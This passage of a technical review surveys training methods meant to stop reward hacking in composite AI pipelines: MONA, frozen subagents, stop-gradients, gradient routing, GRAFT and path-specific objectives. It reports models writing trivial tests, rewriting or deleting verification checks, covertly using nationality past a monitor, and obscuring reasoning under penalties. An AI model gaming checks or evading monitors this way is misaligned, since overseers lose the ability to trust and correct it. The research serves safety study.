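$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

where $s_i$ is the situation at that step and $T$ is the last step. MONA drops the sum over later steps and favours the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

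The status reporter can describe 37 failed records plainly or vaguely, and a lenient grader gives both reports 1.0. Ordinary training adds the chance of finishing on time, so the vague report is worth 1.9 and the plain one 1.5. MONA instead adds an overseer's score, given before anyone knows how the run ends. Suppose the overseer gives the plain report 0.8, because it shows the reviewer what to check, and the vague one 0.3. The totals are then 1.8 and 1.3, so training favours the plain report. This works even if the overseer doesn't know that vague reports prevent reviews, as long as the overseer sees no special merit in them.

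An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of foresight. It can come from the reward, when a person judges an action useful for the future, or from optimization, when training reinforces an action because it led to good results. MONA keeps only the foresight that comes from the reward. The agent might still propose a plan no human would have devised, provided it can explain to the overseer why the plan would work.

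To make the forecast, the overseer may read the agent's own explanation or even commission thousands of hours of research. But the approval must not depend on what happened after the action, because later results would then affect the reward again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out step scores computed from outcomes, including Math-Shepherd's.

In the discussion of the method, Shah suggested an exception for an agent that operates a computer, which is to let the overseer see the immediate consequence of each action. This seemed safe to him and would prevent silly mistakes. The exception could be risky in a short pipeline, where the immediate consequence of a summary may be the final answer.

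### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what an action affects and which rewards count towards it. An agent has a control incentive over anything on a path of arrows from its action to one of those rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this covers every later situation and reward until the end of the episode. Under MONA, it covers only the immediate effect of the action, the immediate reward and the approval.

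A summarizer trained with MONA would therefore have an incentive to impress its overseer, even by manipulation, but none to increase the answerer's score. This conclusion depends on the diagram having no arrow from later events to the approval. The diagram would need that arrow if the overseer checked the results before giving approval.

The theorem covers only part of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designer would reject if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which is enough to earn the high reward alone. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind, which its developers consider more dangerous. A series of actions offers more ways to deceive an overseer, and early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones. The series can also lead to unfamiliar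 situations, where Lindner expects people to trust the numerical reward more than their own understanding.

When each component's turn in a pipeline is a step, a multi-step hack requires several components to contribute. Two of the experiments have this form, although one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, performs both steps.

### Writing tests for one's own code

In the first experiment, the model turns a programming problem description into ten tests, then writes code to pass them. A frozen model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. The code's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. A good score for the tests counts a tenth as much as passing all of them. Under ordinary training, poor tests therefore lower the first step's reward by at most 0.1, while tests that are trivial to pass can raise it by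 far more.

Both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the code's score also counted for the tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting function also made the code eight characters shorter, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the model switched to code that always returned the same value.

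This strategy earned a high measured reward, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers ran each kind of training ten times. Both models tried this strategy during training, but MONA did not reinforce it.

In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked why MONA avoided trivial tests. A trivial test is the easiest to write and can still be correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give it full marks. Lindner replied that such a grader would leave the model with whatever habits it had at the start, since nothing in the training would push it towards trivial tests. He also thought that the actual grader probably favored thorough tests slightly, although its instructions didn't include this. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Like other myopic training,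 MONA can preserve a habit of helping later steps when the alternatives receive equal approval.

### Loan decisions without nationality

The second experiment used invented loan applications. Cash flow, meaning whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses, predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time. The researchers then assigned nationalities so that nationality predicted the decision every time. They wanted a model that ignored nationality, even though using it would earn more reward.

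The model first summarizes the application. A frozen monitor reads the summary and subtracts up to 1 point for any direct or indirect reference to nationality. The model then accepts or rejects the application based only on its summary, earning 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. If it relies on cash flow alone, it can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

Both kinds of training kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002. MONA brought the model close to the limit of 0.4, while ordinary training took it well above, which should be impossible without using nationality.

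To check that nationality was the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same decision as the correct one. A model that relied entirely on nationality would get every decision wrong, and its average reward would fall from 1 to −1. The ordinarily trained model's reward dropped sharply, while the reward of the model trained with MONA hardly changed. Each result was based on five training runs.

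A mistake during the research makes it less clear that the model learned to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded references to nationality. The ordinarily trained model still used nationality without mentioning it in its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment shows that training on the final decision can make a summary carry information that the monitor misses, even without pressure from the monitor.

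Filan also asked why the summaries were useful under MONA, since the first step was not rewarded for helping the decision. Lindner pointed out that each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could include nearly all of those facts. He expected worse results with long applications and short summaries. Many real pipelines use a summarizer because the source is too long, so their overseer would also need to judge whether the summary includes what the decision requires.

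### A camera and two boxes

Long tasks were too hard to study with language models at the time, so the third experiment used a simple simulation. An agent on a grid of sixteen squares should push one box into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

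The approval comes from an expert policy that pushes in one box and then stops. In each situation, the approval equals the reward this expert would go on to collect. Blocking the camera gains little approval because the expert would not use the opportunity to score twice.

They then varied the optimization horizon from one step to the full fifty. Training ignores any reward beyond this horizon, rather than discounting it gradually. With a one-step horizon, the setting MONA uses, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to cheat, first from starting positions where cheating brought reward quickly and eventually from the others.

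Less accurate approval narrowed the range of horizons that worked. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed the task, because it needed to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes. An agent with an intermediate horizon still completed the task without cheating. Lindner was surprised by how little the noise mattered, but he called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. An overseer with a consistent bias towards actions that happen to prepare a hack would be more dangerous.

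A longer horizon does not always increase the total reward, even when the rewards are correct. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets a total of −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path again. Because of examples like this, the researchers could not prove a general rule about how the horizon affects performance or safety.

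To test whether MONA prevents hacking only because agents trained with it rarely find the hack, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated. Training with MONA removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. This supports the explanation that MONA works by changing the agent's incentives, at least in a small simulation with accurate approval.

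### Approval from a frozen partner

The most important result for composite systems comes from a variation on the loan experiment. The researchers kept the one-step horizon but based each summary's approval on whether a frozen decision-maker, given that summary, correctly accepted or rejected the application.

The summarizer could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, because a frozen model now made them. It still learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. As before, changing the nationality changed the decisions, which confirmed that nationality was the cause.

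If $y$ is the summary, $g$ the frozen decision-maker and $R$ the reward for its decision, the approval in this variation is

$$r^A(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(g(y))\right]$$

Training raises the probability of any summary that scores well on this measure, whatever the reason. The frozen model only has to respond to some summaries differently from others, as every useful component does. It doesn't need to learn a code or have a goal concerning the outcome. In the medical example, this kind of approval would favour the slanted summary even if the answerer were frozen.

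An appendix examines how the original hack developed under ordinary training. At several points in training, the researchers gave the model's summaries to a frozen decision-maker and compared the reward it earned with the reward the model earned by making the decisions itself. They expressed the model's advantage as a share of its own reward. For example, if the model earned 0.8 and the frozen decision-maker earned 0.6, the advantage would be 25 percent.

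The advantage was small at first. The summaries exploited ways of reading that the base model already had, so the hack needed little coordination, and Farquhar and colleagues classify it as single-step. Later the advantage rose to about 50 percent because the model had found a better strategy, in which its decisions relied on the summaries in a way the frozen decision-maker could not follow as well.

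The later stage resembles co-adaptation, but the measure alone is not enough to identify it. The MONA-trained model also had an advantage of about 50 percent, because it wrote neutral summaries and then learned to make good decisions from them.

Because the decision's reward never counted for the summary, MONA also prevented the early form of the hack, which needed hardly any coordination. Protection in this experiment therefore depended on keeping the result of the decision out of the summarizer's reward, and freezing the summarizer's partner could not replace that.

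### How far approval may depend on results

Approval can depend on results to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of actions that would help them do so.
2. The overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
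3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and bases the approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result.
6. The agent finishes the real task and the approval reproduces the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning.

The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments. The frozen decision-maker is an example of the fourth method. The scores that C3 and Optimas derive from the rest of a pipeline belong near the bottom of the list, although each score applies to a single output.

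Better forecasts don't always make approval safer. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the prediction and approve of the summary. Filan described the general problem as a dangerous middle level of understanding, where the overseer foresees the high reward but not the bad way the agent would get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the preparation for it, and one who understands how the agent would get it will object.

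For instance, an agent might set up a company or a computer program to pursue a goal. An overseer might correctly expect it to succeed without being able to work out how. Lindner agreed that this would bring the outcome reward into the approval, and said the team had no general solution. A judge who prefers the status reporter's vague report because it will help the run finish on time makes a simpler version of the same mistake.

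### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as flattery that earns a high rating in one reply. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A penalty for long code, not MONA, removed the incentive to do this.

Longer steps give the agent more room to find good strategies, but also more room to deceive the overseer. Lindner recommended the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For example, a developer might stop an agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is sound, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

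The method also gives up good strategies whose value an overseer cannot see in advance. The researchers' example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan was less sure, because Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on the judgments of a strong amateur to see how far the program could surpass its overseer.

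In principle, an agent trained with MONA could surpass its overseer at least somewhat. The researchers prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward, and that if the expert is perfect by that measure, so is the agent. But if the measured reward is flawed, a perfect expert would exploit the flaw, and MONA would teach the agent to do the same. This is close to Ngo's point that approval can reproduce the incentives of far-sighted training. The camera experiment avoided the problem because its expert never pushed in a second box.

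In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought were too weak and too limited in their uses to justify the loss of performance. They recommended better monitoring first and expected MONA to become useful once people could no longer detect or correct serious reward hacking. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust the monitor to find them all.

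### Evidence beyond the main experiments

The researchers built their environments to make reward hacking easy to produce and observe. They had also tried more realistic settings, but struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work with language models. When a reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being hackable, the team agreed these were needed but said its core members had moved on to other work.

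One of the abandoned settings came closer to joint training because it had two learning agents. The agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a price limit in each auction, and the winner's reward was its limit minus the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions. If they took turns winning, both could pay almost nothing. The researchers expected ordinary training across the whole series to produce this turn-taking, and MONA, which treated each auction separately, to produce competitive bidding.

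Agents trained with MONA bid competitively, but so did agents trained the ordinary way. The agents tried several ways of sharing their limits, which raised their rewards, but never settled on one. The researchers suspected that updating several agents at once and using longer episodes had made learning too difficult. The result neither supports nor undermines MONA as a way to prevent cooperation between separately trained components.

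Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval in the camera simulation with approval from learned classifiers. In the original team's released data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 percent of cases, while MONA with exact approval led to the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent and no cheating. In the best run with learned approval, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of cases.

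This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails to push in one box has little opportunity to push in two. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might have become competent or started to cheat.

Heath's classifiers also had to learn from examples labelled as cheating, because the approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of cheating. MONA is meant to work even when the overseer cannot recognize the hack, and using these classifiers does not test that claim.

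## Isolating components from the final score

MONA keeps later results out of the score a component receives. Builders can also leave the score unchanged and control which weights it affects, by freezing components, cutting the gradients between them or giving each its own weights. All of these methods isolate a component by closing one or more of its reward paths. Engineers mostly adopted them for other purposes, such as keeping training stable or removing dangerous knowledge, so little of the evidence concerns myopia directly.

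### Frozen subagents in Kimi K2.5

The clearest industrial example is Moonshot's Agent Swarm, described in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). An orchestrator splits up a task, creates subagents and has them work in parallel. Training updates only the orchestrator while the subagents stay frozen, and the training objective excludes everything the subagents write. The orchestrator receives their reports as observations, much as it would receive a search engine's results.

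The Kimi Team gives two reasons for this design, neither of them about safety. The first is that credit is ambiguous, since the final answer, whether right or wrong, does not show which subagents worked well. The second is that training several components together is unstable.

The orchestrator's reward combines the score for the final result with temporary bonuses for parallel work and finished subtasks. Without the bonus for parallel work, an orchestrator may settle into doing all the work itself. The bonus for finished subtasks discourages it from creating subagents with nothing useful to do just to get the parallel-work bonus.

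The Kimi Team also limits the length of a run, measured in what it calls critical steps. A stage's critical steps are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents then take 4, 6 and 10, the stage uses 11 critical steps, although the system has taken 21 steps in all. The orchestrator therefore benefits from dividing work evenly.

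On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6 percent, or 74.9 percent with a method for discarding old context. The swarm scored 78.4 percent. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many separate facts, the swarm raised the F1 score from 72.7 to 79.0 and finished up to 4.5 times faster. These figures, which come from the developer, compare a swarm with a single agent, so they don't measure how much performance was lost by freezing the subagents. Measuring that loss would require comparing the swarm with a second one whose subagents were trained.

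### What freezing removes from the objective

Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, work out what a frozen component contributes to a change in the system's reward. Suppose training changes the policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. For each decision in a recorded run, let $\rho_t$ be its new probability divided by its old one. The change in expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t (\rho_t - 1)A_t\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t<u} (\rho_t - 1)(\rho_u - 1)A_u\Bigr] + \dots$$

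The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the decision does than the old policy's average from that point. The first sum covers single decisions, the second covers pairs, and later sums cover larger groups. A frozen worker's probabilities never change, so its ratio is always 1, its factor is 0, and every term that contains one of its decisions disappears.

The orchestrator's own decisions can still depend on one another. Suppose calling a fact-checker carries a reward penalty of 0.05, and letting the writer read all earlier reports carries a penalty of 0.02 for the extra text. Doing both raises the success rate by 0.30, but doing only one leaves it unchanged. Compared with a policy that does neither, either change alone lowers the reward, while both together raise it by 0.23. Calling the fact-checker is worthwhile only because it prepares for the later decision to let the writer read the reports.

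Common training methods use only the sum over single decisions. Liu and Xiong prove that an update rule that ignores interactions can lose half of the attainable gain, and leaving out the pairs lowered their own method's accuracy by 7 to 17 points on two coding benchmarks. Builders therefore have a practical reason to credit an orchestrator for preparing its own later steps, and freezing the workers does not shorten the orchestrator's horizon.

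### Instructions, selection and refreshed checkpoints

A frozen subagent's weights stay fixed, but its behaviour still depends on what it reads, and in Kimi's system a trained orchestrator writes its assignments. An orchestrator that loses reward when runs finish late could learn to tell a frozen status reporter to mention only faults that stop the work. The final score would then influence the reporter through its instructions, as it does in prompt revision, except that the orchestrator writes a new prompt for every task.

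An orchestrator with fewer choices has less of this influence. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian et al., 2025) presents Puppeteer, whose orchestrator only picks which agent acts next from a fixed pool. Each agent combines a model, a way of reasoning and a set of tools. The policy gradient applies only to these picks, and the reward is the quality of the solution minus the cost of computation. Liu and Xiong's orchestrator also decides which earlier outputs a worker may read, so it could learn to withhold part of a log from the reporter without writing any text.

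A fixed pool also limits what training can achieve, because the orchestrator can only recombine existing abilities. When every agent ran on the same small Llama model, training raised Puppeteer's average over four benchmarks from 0.51 to 0.61. With a mixture of small models, training raised the average only from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores fell on two of the four.

The orchestrator in *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes more detailed instructions than Puppeteer's. It proposes an intermediate goal, plans subtasks for it, assigns them to frozen executors, and uses the results to set the next goal. With the same executors, E3-ORCH scored higher than Puppeteer on all seven benchmarks, including 20.5 percent to 14.3 percent on GAIA, a test of research tasks. The two systems also estimate credit differently, so the richer instructions may explain only part of the gap.

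Liu and colleagues trained the orchestrator with one set of executors and then tested it with a stronger set. Its average lead over the best competing system across the seven benchmarks was 2.4 points with the original executors and 2.1 with the replacements. MMOA-RAG lost much more of its lead when its retriever changed, so this orchestrator seems to have co-adapted little with its executors. But the strongest competitors had trained under the same settings, so the comparison would hide any loss they shared with the orchestrator.

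The final score also affects how often the orchestrator calls each frozen executor. During training, the share of calls that went to the weaker and cheaper executor rose from 59 to 75 percent on a set of mathematics problems but fell from 55 to 32 percent on simulated household tasks. An orchestrator with two frozen status reporters could similarly learn to call the vaguer one more often. The loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker also showed that a component that is still learning can exploit a frozen component's existing behavior.

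Frozen weights keep whatever tendencies their earlier training rewarded, including any from training on the results of long tasks. Kimi's subagents come from "fixed intermediate policy checkpoints", versions of the model saved partway through training. The Kimi Team also changes the subagents while training the orchestrator, starting with small ones and then moving to larger ones.

Suppose a developer froze the subagents during each round of training, then refreshed them between rounds by copying in the weights of the trained orchestrator. No subagent would receive a gradient for its own work, but its new weights would include every update the orchestrator received from training on the final score. Some of those updates could change how the subagent writes reports, so the final score could still influence its behavior despite the freezing.

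This can happen without a deliberate refresh. Moonshot released the finished K2.5 model, and anyone who runs it in every role is using outcome-trained weights for the subagents. A developer could avoid this by always taking the subagents from a checkpoint saved before any training on final results, but those subagents would miss later improvements. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much a refresh changes a subagent's behaviour.

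### Cutting the gradient between modules

When components pass numbers to each other, builders can keep training both and cut only the gradient between them. The stop-gradient operator passes a value forward unchanged but treats its derivative as zero. In the earlier two-component example, a stop-gradient on the link removes the part of the first component's gradient that comes back from the outcome, and only the local part remains:

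$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = r'(y)\,\frac{dy}{d\theta}$$

In the numerical version of that example, the gradient falls from 72 to 0 because there is no local score, so the first component stops learning. This design therefore needs a good local objective. The second component still learns from the outcome and can adapt to whatever the first one sends.

*Putting An End to End-to-End* (2019) applied this to a whole network with a method called Greedy InfoMax. It divides the network into modules and gives each a contrastive loss, which teaches the module to distinguish related inputs from unrelated ones. Data passes through all the modules as usual, but no gradient crosses from one to another. Myopic descent later blocked gradients in a similar way between the positions of a text. The stated benefits of Greedy InfoMax were less overfitting, lower memory use and the ability to train modules at different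 times. The results were also relevant to whether brains could learn without sending errors back through many layers.

The cut can hurt performance. *LoCo* (2020) reports that Greedy InfoMax had matched an older method on a small set of images, but that adding the same cuts to SimCLR, a stronger method, lowered performance significantly. Closing the gap required further techniques. A module trained without feedback on whether its features helped the next module may discard information the next module needs, as the book summarizer did with details that became important only later.

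In a text pipeline, no gradient crosses the link between components. The equivalent cut is to remove the outcome reward from the component's own policy-gradient term, which is technically easy. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) does something similar within a single model's output. It multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by 1 if the token belongs to the reasoning and by 0 if it belongs to the answer, so the reward directly reinforces only the reasoning. A builder could use the same kind of mask to exclude a planner's tokens from an update based on the final score. But if the planner and the answerer share weights, training on the answerer's tokens would still change the planner.

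### Routing gradients inside one model

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed a more selective version of the stop-gradient. They choose a mask $m$ for each piece of training data and replace a layer's output $h$ with

$$m\,h + (1 - m)\,\text{sg}(h)$$

Here $\text{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operator. The value is $h$ for any mask, so the mask doesn't change the network's output. It only determines which parts of the network learn from that piece of data.

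Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. They sent gradients for the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the compressed code and those for 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every smaller digit. In another test, they routed the word "California" to a single internal dimension of a language model. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, although nobody had routed them there. The researchers call this effect absorption, and it means that incomplete labels can still be useful.

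In a composite system where one model plays every role, builders could route the summarizer's local score to one group of weights and the outcome reward to another, but this would control only what each group learns from. If both groups remain active while the model writes a summary, the outcome-trained weights still influence the summary. To prevent this, builders would have to switch those weights off whenever the model acts as the summarizer, which comes close to giving the summarizer a separate model.

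Later methods for removing dangerous knowledge include such a switch. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lets dangerous data update only a designated group of weights, and sets that group to zero during part of the training on ordinary data so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. It also blocks updates to the other weights directly instead of blocking the gradients of their outputs. Blocking the outputs' gradients disturbs learning elsewhere and still lets some layers outside the group learn from the dangerous data.

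*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to a mixture-of-experts model, in which routers send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Dangerous data updates one set of experts and general data updates another, but both update the routers. The routers can therefore learn from the dangerous data even though most of the model cannot. Similarly, in a pipeline with isolated components and an orchestrator trained on outcomes, the orchestrator can still learn from the final score even though the components cannot.

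### A removable adapter for bad behaviour

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, the closest application to outcome rewards. GRAFT adds two small groups of weights, called adapters, to a frozen language model. A monitor checks each run for reward hacking. Flagged runs update only the "forget" adapter, and all other runs update both. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its behaviour from the monitor.

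GRAFT was tested on number puzzles in which the model, Qwen3-8B, returned a solution and the code that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, deleting a rule from the check, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. Without intervention, the model learned to replace the check in most runs. With a penalty for flagged runs, it stopped doing that but deleted a rule in about 26 percent of runs. Developers who relied on the monitor would have thought this model no longer cheated.

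With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38 percent of runs, but the rate fell nearly to zero once the researchers deleted the forget adapter. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. A model trained without routing still cheated about 22 percent of the time after an adapter was deleted, so routing caused much of the effect.

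GRAFT does not make a component myopic. Unflagged runs still train the retained adapter on the final reward, so a summarizer could learn any preparation that the monitor didn't flag and that had little in common with what it did flag. The method also needs a second training environment, without opportunities to cheat, to keep the retained adapter working on its own. GRAFT's advantage over full isolation is that the component can still learn from most final results.

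### Reasoning and answer as two components

Developers who share weights between roles face a problem that has already appeared in single reasoning models. Developers may want to check the reasoning such a model writes before its answer for signs of bad behaviour. Training against a monitor of the reasoning can teach the model to hide that behaviour, so OpenAI had proposed training only against monitors of the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) shows that penalising the answer can still change the reasoning.

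Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. The task reward is $T$, and the penalty $P$, which is zero or negative, depends only on the answer. The policy gradient then has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,(T + P)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)\,(T + P)\bigr]$$

The first term applies the answer's penalty to the reasoning. If reasoning that mentions a cheat tends to lead to answers that mention it, training makes such reasoning rarer. To prevent this, Drori and colleagues drop $P$ from this term, a method they call reward targeting.

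The second term is meant to change only how the model answers. But the same weights $\theta$ also produce the reasoning, so even with reward targeting, a habit of avoiding certain words in the answer can spread to the reasoning. The remedy is to use separate models for reasoning and answering. Reward targeting is still needed, because without it the first term trains the reasoning model on the penalty. With both, the reasoning model learns from $T$ and the answering model from $T + P$.

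A pipeline in which one model both summarizes and answers has the same structure, and the outcome reward is the signal to keep away from the summaries. In the example of the five medical trials, suppose the model's tendency to write the slanted summary is the sum of two weights, one used only for summarizing and one shared with answering. The summarizer learns only from a grader that scores the faithful version 0.1 higher, which gives each weight a gradient of −0.025 when the model is equally likely to write either version. Suppose the shared weight also makes answers leave out qualifications, and that such answers earn 0.3 more outcome reward. If the model is equally likely to leave them out or include them, this adds 0.075 to the shared weight's gradient. The gradients on the two weights then sum to $-0.025 - 0.025 + 0.075 = +0.025$, so the model becomes more likely to slant its summaries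 even though nobody rewarded it for slanting them.

Drori and colleagues tested the remedies in three settings, averaging the results over ten runs in each. In the first, Qwen3-8B could reliably solve a puzzle only by reading the answer from the program that checked it. Penalizing any mention of this in the model's visible output also made such mentions rarer in its reasoning, though the model kept reading the answer. Using both remedies together completely removed the penalty's effect on the reasoning and kept the training reward high.

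In the second setting, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty if the output contained the expanded derivative. Under ordinary training, the expanded derivative also disappeared from the reasoning. The combined remedies restored most of it while the training reward stayed the same.

A reader pointed out that the second setting does not show concealment. The unwanted behaviour was writing the expanded derivative, so if the derivative appeared nowhere, the model had stopped the behaviour. The researchers agreed and clarified this in a revision. The result is still relevant to isolation because it shows that a penalty on one part of the output can greatly change another.

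In the third setting, Qwen3-4B received questions with hints that revealed the answers, and was penalized for outputs that mentioned the hint. Either remedy alone kept the use of hints visible in the reasoning, but lowered the training reward. Using both made the reasoning about as informative as it had been without any penalty, but brought the training reward close to zero. Because this reward combines task success with the penalty, a value near zero could mean that the model answered badly, mentioned the hints, or both. Drori and colleagues describe the remedies as a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning that they improve monitoring or task performance without worsening the other, but that description fits the first two settings better than the third.

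Even with both remedies, the penalty can affect the reasoning model indirectly. It changes the answering model, and the reasoning model's task reward depends on how the answering model uses the reasoning. The reasoning model may therefore adapt to the changes that the penalty caused. A summarizer trained only on a local score would not adapt in this way, provided that the grader does not take the answerer into account.

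### Excluding one route from the reward

Removing the outcome reward from a component's training also removes the incentive for harmless preparation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a narrower change in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer specifies a "delicate state", a part of the environment that the agent should not use as a means to an end. Training then counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate state.

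To calculate this, the designer first estimates the value $\bar z$ that the delicate state $Z$ would have had if the agent had taken some default action. The score for an action $a$ is the expected reward if the agent takes $a$ but $Z$ still has its default value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{do}(a,\; Z = \bar z)\right]$$

The word "do" means that the calculation sets these values directly, regardless of what would have caused them in reality. Changing $Z$ cannot raise this score, so the agent has no incentive to control $Z$.

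In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path earns 1, and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. When the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the calculation assumes that the person is still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if the agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person by accident, it then takes the short path because the person is no longer in the way. It earns 1.43 on average when 10 percent of its actions are random.

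The status reporter shows how this could work in a pipeline. The vague report leads to more on-time finishes only because the plain one triggers a review. If the review is the delicate state and the plain report is the default, the calculation includes a review after either report. This lowers the vague report's chance of an on-time finish from 90 to 50 percent, the same as the plain report's, so the outcome reward no longer gives it an advantage. With the strict grader, the gradient is then −0.075, the same as it would be without the outcome reward.

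Unlike full isolation, this approach leaves useful effects in place. Suppose naming the fault also helped the next worker avoid it, which raised the chance of finishing on time by five percentage points. The plain report would get credit for that, and even with the lenient grader the gradient would be −0.0125, towards the plain report. As in the ice-cream example, though, a reporter trained this way might still take advantage when a review did not happen for some other reason.

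Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tried the method in the recommendation simulation where context swapping had failed. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender legitimately earn users' loyalty. Population-based training selected recommenders by the path-specific score instead of the ordinary one. Users' interests changed less, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping slowed the change at first but eventually led to more of it. It only weakens the incentive, partly because each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced.

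One of the method's two main limits is that removing an incentive does not stop side effects. Even random recommendations changed the simulated users' interests somewhat, because users came to like whatever they saw. A reporter might also write vague reports simply because they are short. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that an agent without an incentive to influence it is unlikely to damage it. They know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

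The other limit is that experiments in the real environment cannot separate the two kinds of effect beyond a single step, because one intermediate event can lie on both a permitted and an excluded route. The designer needs a simulator or further assumptions to separate them. This is easier in software pipelines, where engineers can rerun the later components with the review forced to happen, much as C3 reruns them from alternative messages. They still have to know in advance which route to exclude.

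### Which designs close which paths

The table compares the designs by four ways the final score can influence a component. Credit means that the component's own training signal includes later results. Shared weights carry updates made for another role. Instructions from an outcome-trained component can change how the component receiving them behaves. Selection occurs when developers or an outer loop choose between versions by their final results. Designs that only change gradients don't prevent selection.

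| Design | Credit | Shared weights | Instructions | Selection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the component | Closed | Closed until someone refreshes it from a trained model | Open | Open | It cannot improve |
| Freezing only the other components | Open | Closed | Closed | Open | The others cannot improve |
| Stop-gradient, or no outcome reward in the component's own term | Closed | Open if roles share weights | Open | Open | It needs a good local objective |
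| Separate weights alone | Open | Closed | Open | Open | More models to train and run |
| Separate weights and no outcome reward | Closed | Closed | Open | Open | Possible large loss of reward |
| GRAFT | Closed for flagged runs only | Closed for flagged runs only | Open | Open | A monitor and a second training environment |
| Path-specific objective | Closed for the excluded route only | Open if roles share weights | Open | Closed for the excluded route if selection uses the same score | A simulator or reliable reruns |

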